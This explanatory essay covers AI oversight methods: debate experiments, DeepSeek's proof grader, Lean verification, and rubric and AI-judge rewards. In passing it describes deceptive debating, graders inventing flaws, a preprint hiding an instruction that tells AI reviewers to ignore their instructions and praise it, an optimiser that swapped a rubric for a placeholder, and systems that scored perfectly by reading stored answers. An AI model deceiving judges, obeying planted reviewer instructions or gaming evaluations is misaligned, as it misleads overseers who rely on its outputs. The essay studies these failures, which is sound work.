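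Researchers could refute the reply by training debaters more and more intensively to win on questions with known answers. If the judge's accuracy fell as training increased, misleading the judge would have become easier than exposing the deception. The evidence so far is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind when nothing was hidden from the judge. Both studies only instructed existing models to argue for a side. Such models have usually had training that encourages honesty, which may make them unusually poor at defending falsehoods.

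*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth, and the oversight claim is about tasks where people have no grounds for confidence. Each person talked with one AI and no opponent, so the results count against consultancy more than debate. But truth also had a smaller advantage with AI persuaders than with human ones, which may mean that the advantage shrinks as persuaders improve.

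Obfuscated arguments could also make debate fail, because an opponent who cannot find the error cannot show it to the judge. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that should reduce this risk, but the experiments described here did not test them.

### Where the reference answers come from

The designs differ from plain AI feedback both in what they give the judge and in what the researchers check the verdict against.

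| Design | Judge | What the judge is given | What the verdict is checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI feedback | An AI model | The prompt and two answers | Often nothing; otherwise human preferences |
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts | A question and a conversation with the model | Exam keys and careful readers' answers |
| Recchia and colleagues | Non-experts | The model's answer, and in one study the web | Answers verified by experts |
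| Khan and colleagues | People or AI models without the story | Two opposing arguments with verified quotations | Careful readers' answers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mostly weaker AI models | Two opposing arguments, sometimes about a hidden article | Benchmark answer keys |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | The problem, one answer and a critic's view of it | Hidden tests and exact solutions |

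The last column makes these experiments tests of the oversight claim, because a judge gets credit for being right where an unaided person would be wrong. Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones, so they could not have shown that the AI judge was better than people.

But reference answers exist only because lawyers, surgeons, careful readers or people who write software tests had already answered every question. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is hard to verify that an oversight method works because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that need it.

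Even on tasks that people can settle, the reference answers may be wrong, and debate can make this problem worse. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of coding problems, judges appeared to approve 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. After investigating, the researchers blamed much of this on the benchmark. In one problem, the task was to list a series of dates including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked all three wrong. An automated review found faults in 57% of the 1,140 problems, mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty or weak tests.

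The researchers could settle that dispute by counting the days. If a judge and a reference answer disagreed about a problem at the limit of expert knowledge, the researchers would need another way to tell which was wrong.

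## AI graders for mathematical proofs and expert work

Developers usually train models in mathematics on problems with a numerical answer, because a program can check the answer against a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out two limits of this method in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof, which has no final number to check. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained an AI grader to score proofs without a worked solution to compare them with, then trained a proof-writing model on the grader's scores. Most of the oversight experiments only measured a judge's verdicts, but DeepSeek used the verdicts as the training reward, on work that few people are qualified to mark.

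### Training the grader

The team collected 17,503 problems, mainly from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and had one of DeepSeek's existing models write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those that were generally sound but had small errors or omissions, and 0 to those that were fundamentally flawed.

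The grader is itself a language model, and it learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, writes down any flaws it finds, and gives a score. Its reward is

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's. If the expert gave 0, the grader earns 1 for a score of 0, half as much for 0.5, and nothing for 1.

This reward does not depend on the written criticism. If a proof fails at its fourth step and the expert gives it 0, a grader that invents an error in the second step and also gives 0 earns the full reward. To fix this, experts rated a set of the grader's analyses on whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis rated 0 for inventing a flaw earns nothing, even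 when its score is right.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. This addresses a problem in Bai and colleagues' 2022 work, where the model's critiques were often wrong and training did not penalise the errors. But the second model both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the grader learning what the second model scores highly rather than from better analyses.

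### Rewarding a model for admitting mistakes

The proof writer starts each round of training as a copy of the grader, so its improvement does not come from a stronger judge. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tends to call the proof correct, even when a separate grader easily finds flaws. They therefore reward the self-assessment too. As long as the model follows the required format, its reward is

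$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the second model's rating of the self-assessment. With m at its maximum of 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Writer gives itself 0 | Writer gives itself 0.5 | Writer gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

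A writer whose proof has failed scores higher by admitting it, and higher still by fixing the flaw before finishing. But the formula rewards agreement with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is right. In the bottom row, the writer loses 0.12 by mentioning a flaw that the grader missed.

### Labelling new proofs without people

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. The team first had the grader analyse each proof several times, to point the experts towards possible flaws. Reviewing a reported flaw turned out to be easier than finding one from scratch, so the team automated the review as well:

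1. The grader analyses a proof n times, independently.
2. Whenever it reports a flaw, the model reviews that report m times. The report stands if most of the reviews confirm it.
3. If at least k of the reports that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no report of a flaw stands, the proof gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Running a grader repeatedly helps because it may occasionally catch a flaw it usually misses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, eight analyses have a 57% chance of catching it at least once, and 64 have a 99.9% chance. False alarms also accumulate. A grader that wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time has a 73% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. If the reviews threw out 95% of these false reports, the chance that at least one survived would fall to about 6%.

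These figures hold only if every flaw has some chance of being caught. If the grader cannot detect a certain kind of error, it will miss it all 64 times. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next version of the grader learns from that label to accept the flawed argument.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give neither the number of proofs checked nor the rate of agreement, which would bear most directly on the oversight claim. They also did not train a comparison model on expert labels for the same proofs, so the experiment cannot show how much using automatic labels helped or hurt.

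### Marks from human experts

The competition results are better evidence, because experts marked the final proofs. For each of the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then rewrote the best proofs using the criticisms, until one proof passed all 64 analyses or it had completed 16 rounds.

| Contest | Fully solved | Share of points |
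|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The third is 118 points out of 120, and the best human competitor scored 90.

The proofs for the 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other four problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. A grader that often approved bad proofs would have led the search to bad proofs, and the experts would have marked them down. But with only 20 proofs, even if no wrong proof passed all 64 checks, the true error rate among proofs that pass could be up to about 14%.

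The paper's other comparisons are less independent. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with that grader.

The grader can mark olympiad proofs that ordinary crowdworkers could not, however many the developer hired. Trained mathematicians could mark them, and they supplied the original scores and the final marks. The results therefore support the modest version of the oversight claim, which concerns work that people cannot judge within the developer's budget. A few expert judgements remained very useful even as the proofs became harder to mark. The results give much less reason to trust the grader on proofs that experts cannot mark either.

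Research mathematics also differs from a contest. Under DeepSeek's grading instructions, a proof can't get full marks if it relies on a published result without proving it. Most research papers would fail under that rule because they build on other people's theorems. Without the rule, the grader would have to determine whether a cited theorem exists and applies. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

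### What a formal proof checker does

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof without anyone's judgement. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. In the talk *Lean*, the system's chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses that the kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it independently. Both matter because even Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through.

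An AI grader reads a proof as prose, so the way it is written can influence the grade. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. It told them to ignore their other instructions and review the paper favourably. Confident writing and hidden requests have no effect on Lean's kernel, because it does not weigh arguments. Training a model on Lean's verdicts is a strong alternative to AI feedback, since the verdicts come from a proof-checking program rather than an AI model. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad.

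Lean checks a proof against the statement someone has typed, which may not be the one they meant. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. One way to formalise it is to state that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the writer leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of that statement, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture.

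People therefore still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. That is usually far less work than checking the proof, and it doesn't grow with the proof's length. A mathematician who understands a question can rely on a formal answer that would take years to follow. This is the kind of oversight that AI feedback is supposed to provide, but here it comes from the proof checker rather than an AI grader, and it only covers questions that someone can state in the checker's language.

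### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was also publishing formal proofs in the language Lean and procedures for revising the papers. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

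OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a subject few people could judge. Retraction Watch also reports that the company revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

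None of the three papers came with Lean code, so Lean did not catch the error. It got past whatever informal checks OpenAI had made before the release and was found within a day of publication. It is unclear whether a person or an AI model found it. Of the roughly 400 papers without code, three were withdrawn. That rate, below 1%, is low for new mathematics, but it counts only the errors that someone had found. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more would turn up.

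The papers with Lean code raise the other problem, which is whether the code proves the intended result. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the release.

Some mismatches were already known by then. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never stated that the code covered every main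 theorem, but someone who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed it did.

A Lean proof whose statement matches the written theorem shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still have gaps. Researchers testing an AI grader of written proofs could use formalised results to catch it approving false theorems. They would still need people to check whether it notices flawed proofs of true theorems.

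### When the expert's answer is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by experts, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The physicists recently had to correct their own answer key because of an AI model. The team considered using an AI judge to compare formulas, which can take many equivalent forms, but decided that this would add another source of error, so it asked for numerical answers instead.

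OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. At first it appeared to have got several more wrong, but when the team examined these cases with the experts who had contributed them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

On a test of this size, each faulty reference answer takes two percentage points off a correct model's score. In training, it would penalise the model for being right. The problem grows as models improve. Suppose an answer key is right on 94 of 100 problems and a model is right on 98, and they are never wrong on the same problem. They disagree on eight problems, and the key is wrong on six of those.

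This is direct evidence that an AI model can be right where experts are wrong, which agreement with human labels could never show. But Astra was solving problems, not grading other people's answers. The experts could also recognise their mistakes once they had reason to look, so they were still able to judge these problems. The team looked again because Astra's answers differed from the key, so a mistake shared by both would not have prompted a second look. Shared mistakes are more likely because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own solutions.

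### Rubrics for work that nobody can check mechanically

Medical advice, contracts and business plans have no equivalent of Lean, and often no single right answer. Developers increasingly train models for such work with rubric-based rewards. An expert writes a list of criteria for a particular prompt and gives each a number of points. An AI judge then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the share of points earned becomes the reward:

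$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. A doctor might give five points for telling the user to call an ambulance, three for listing the symptoms that make it more urgent, and two for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7.

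A constitution gives an AI judge the same general principles for every prompt, whereas a rubric gives it a specialist's view of one case. With a rubric for a medical question, the judge can check whether an answer mentions an ambulance, for example, without needing the expertise to decide whether the advice is good medicine. This saves a lot of expert time. If a doctor needs five minutes to mark an answer, marking 1,000 answers to the same question by hand would take about 83 hours, compared with perhaps 20 minutes to write a rubric that the AI judge can apply to all of them.

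The saving depends on the doctor's criteria covering everything that matters. If the same answer also recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it would still earn 0.7, because no criterion mentions doses. Experts can deduct points for mistakes they foresee, but reinforcement learning produces many answers nobody foresaw and favours whichever score well.

The judge's instructions can make this limit stricter. *PhysMaster* (2025) includes a prompt for grading an AI system's physics research, used for evaluation and not as a training reward. The judge must compare each answer strictly with the rubric, list the items it meets and misses, and give reasons based only on the rubric. These rules prevent the judge from replacing the expert's standards with its own, but they also prevent it from reporting a serious error that the expert did not anticipate.

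Giving the judge more freedom has its own risks. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, warn that a judge working from its own knowledge may penalise a valid approach simply because it is unfamiliar. They favour judges that look for evidence before deciding, for example by checking a recommended dose against current prescribing information. Such a judge could catch the dangerous painkiller. In their comparison, however, these judges did better than ordinary ones on only some tests.

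### A judge of contracts and code

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on optimising against an AI judge in expert work. It describes several months of running AI systems that review commercial contracts, check compliance with company policy and rate code quality. One AI model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. This method changes a model's instructions, not the model itself, but like reinforcement learning, it selects whatever the evaluation favours.

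On the code task, an AI judge rated 54 collections of code from 1 to 5 using a rubric. Its ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. In one run, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote replies that the software could not read, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 for every collection. The average error fell to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

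Using average error as the measure partly explains this result. If experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 3, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1, while one that gives every program a 3 has an average error of only 0.67, even though only the first judge ranks the programs correctly. DeepSeek's training method compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same problem, so scores that were always one point too high would do no harm, but identical scores would give the model nothing to learn from.

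Wahi then rewrote the rubric over six rounds to bring the judge's scores closer to the reference ratings, but progress stalled. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. It is also hard to know how well any version agreed with experts, because senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 collections. The other 39 were rated by an AI model that had been tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. A model can fit 15 examples closely and still do worse on new ones, so the 0.96 mostly measures one AI's disagreement with another.

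Human labels also caused trouble. People labelled whether each contract clause broke a policy, but a data-loading error reversed some of the labels. The optimiser then deleted correct rules to match the wrong labels. In TheoPhysEval, a similar disagreement led people to correct the answer key. An automatic loop changes the model to fit the key even when the key is wrong.

Wahi's remedy is to treat the AI judge's verdict as advice and use mechanical checks to decide the result. One check uses "canary" cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. This precaution is sensible because in one test the systems scored 100% by reading stored answers when their true ability was 68%. But mechanical checks also make mistakes. To test whether a system had found the right passage in a contract, Wahi required the words it quoted to overlap with the reviewer's by at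 least half. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the system quoted only the 18 that mattered, the overlap was 45% and a correct answer failed. Word overlap only approximates what a lawyer means by the right passage, so it can't settle whether an answer is correct the way Lean's rules settle whether a proof is valid.

For now, AI graders mostly extend the reach of experts in these fields. They may go beyond any single expert, for instance by applying a cardiologist's and a pharmacologist's rubrics to the same answer, but the knowledge still comes from people who could have marked their own part of it. To show that a grader's judgement was better than that of the people who wrote its rubric, researchers would need a way to settle their disagreements. The physicists could redo a calculation, but the first independent test of a contract may be a court case years later, and most contracts never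 reach court.
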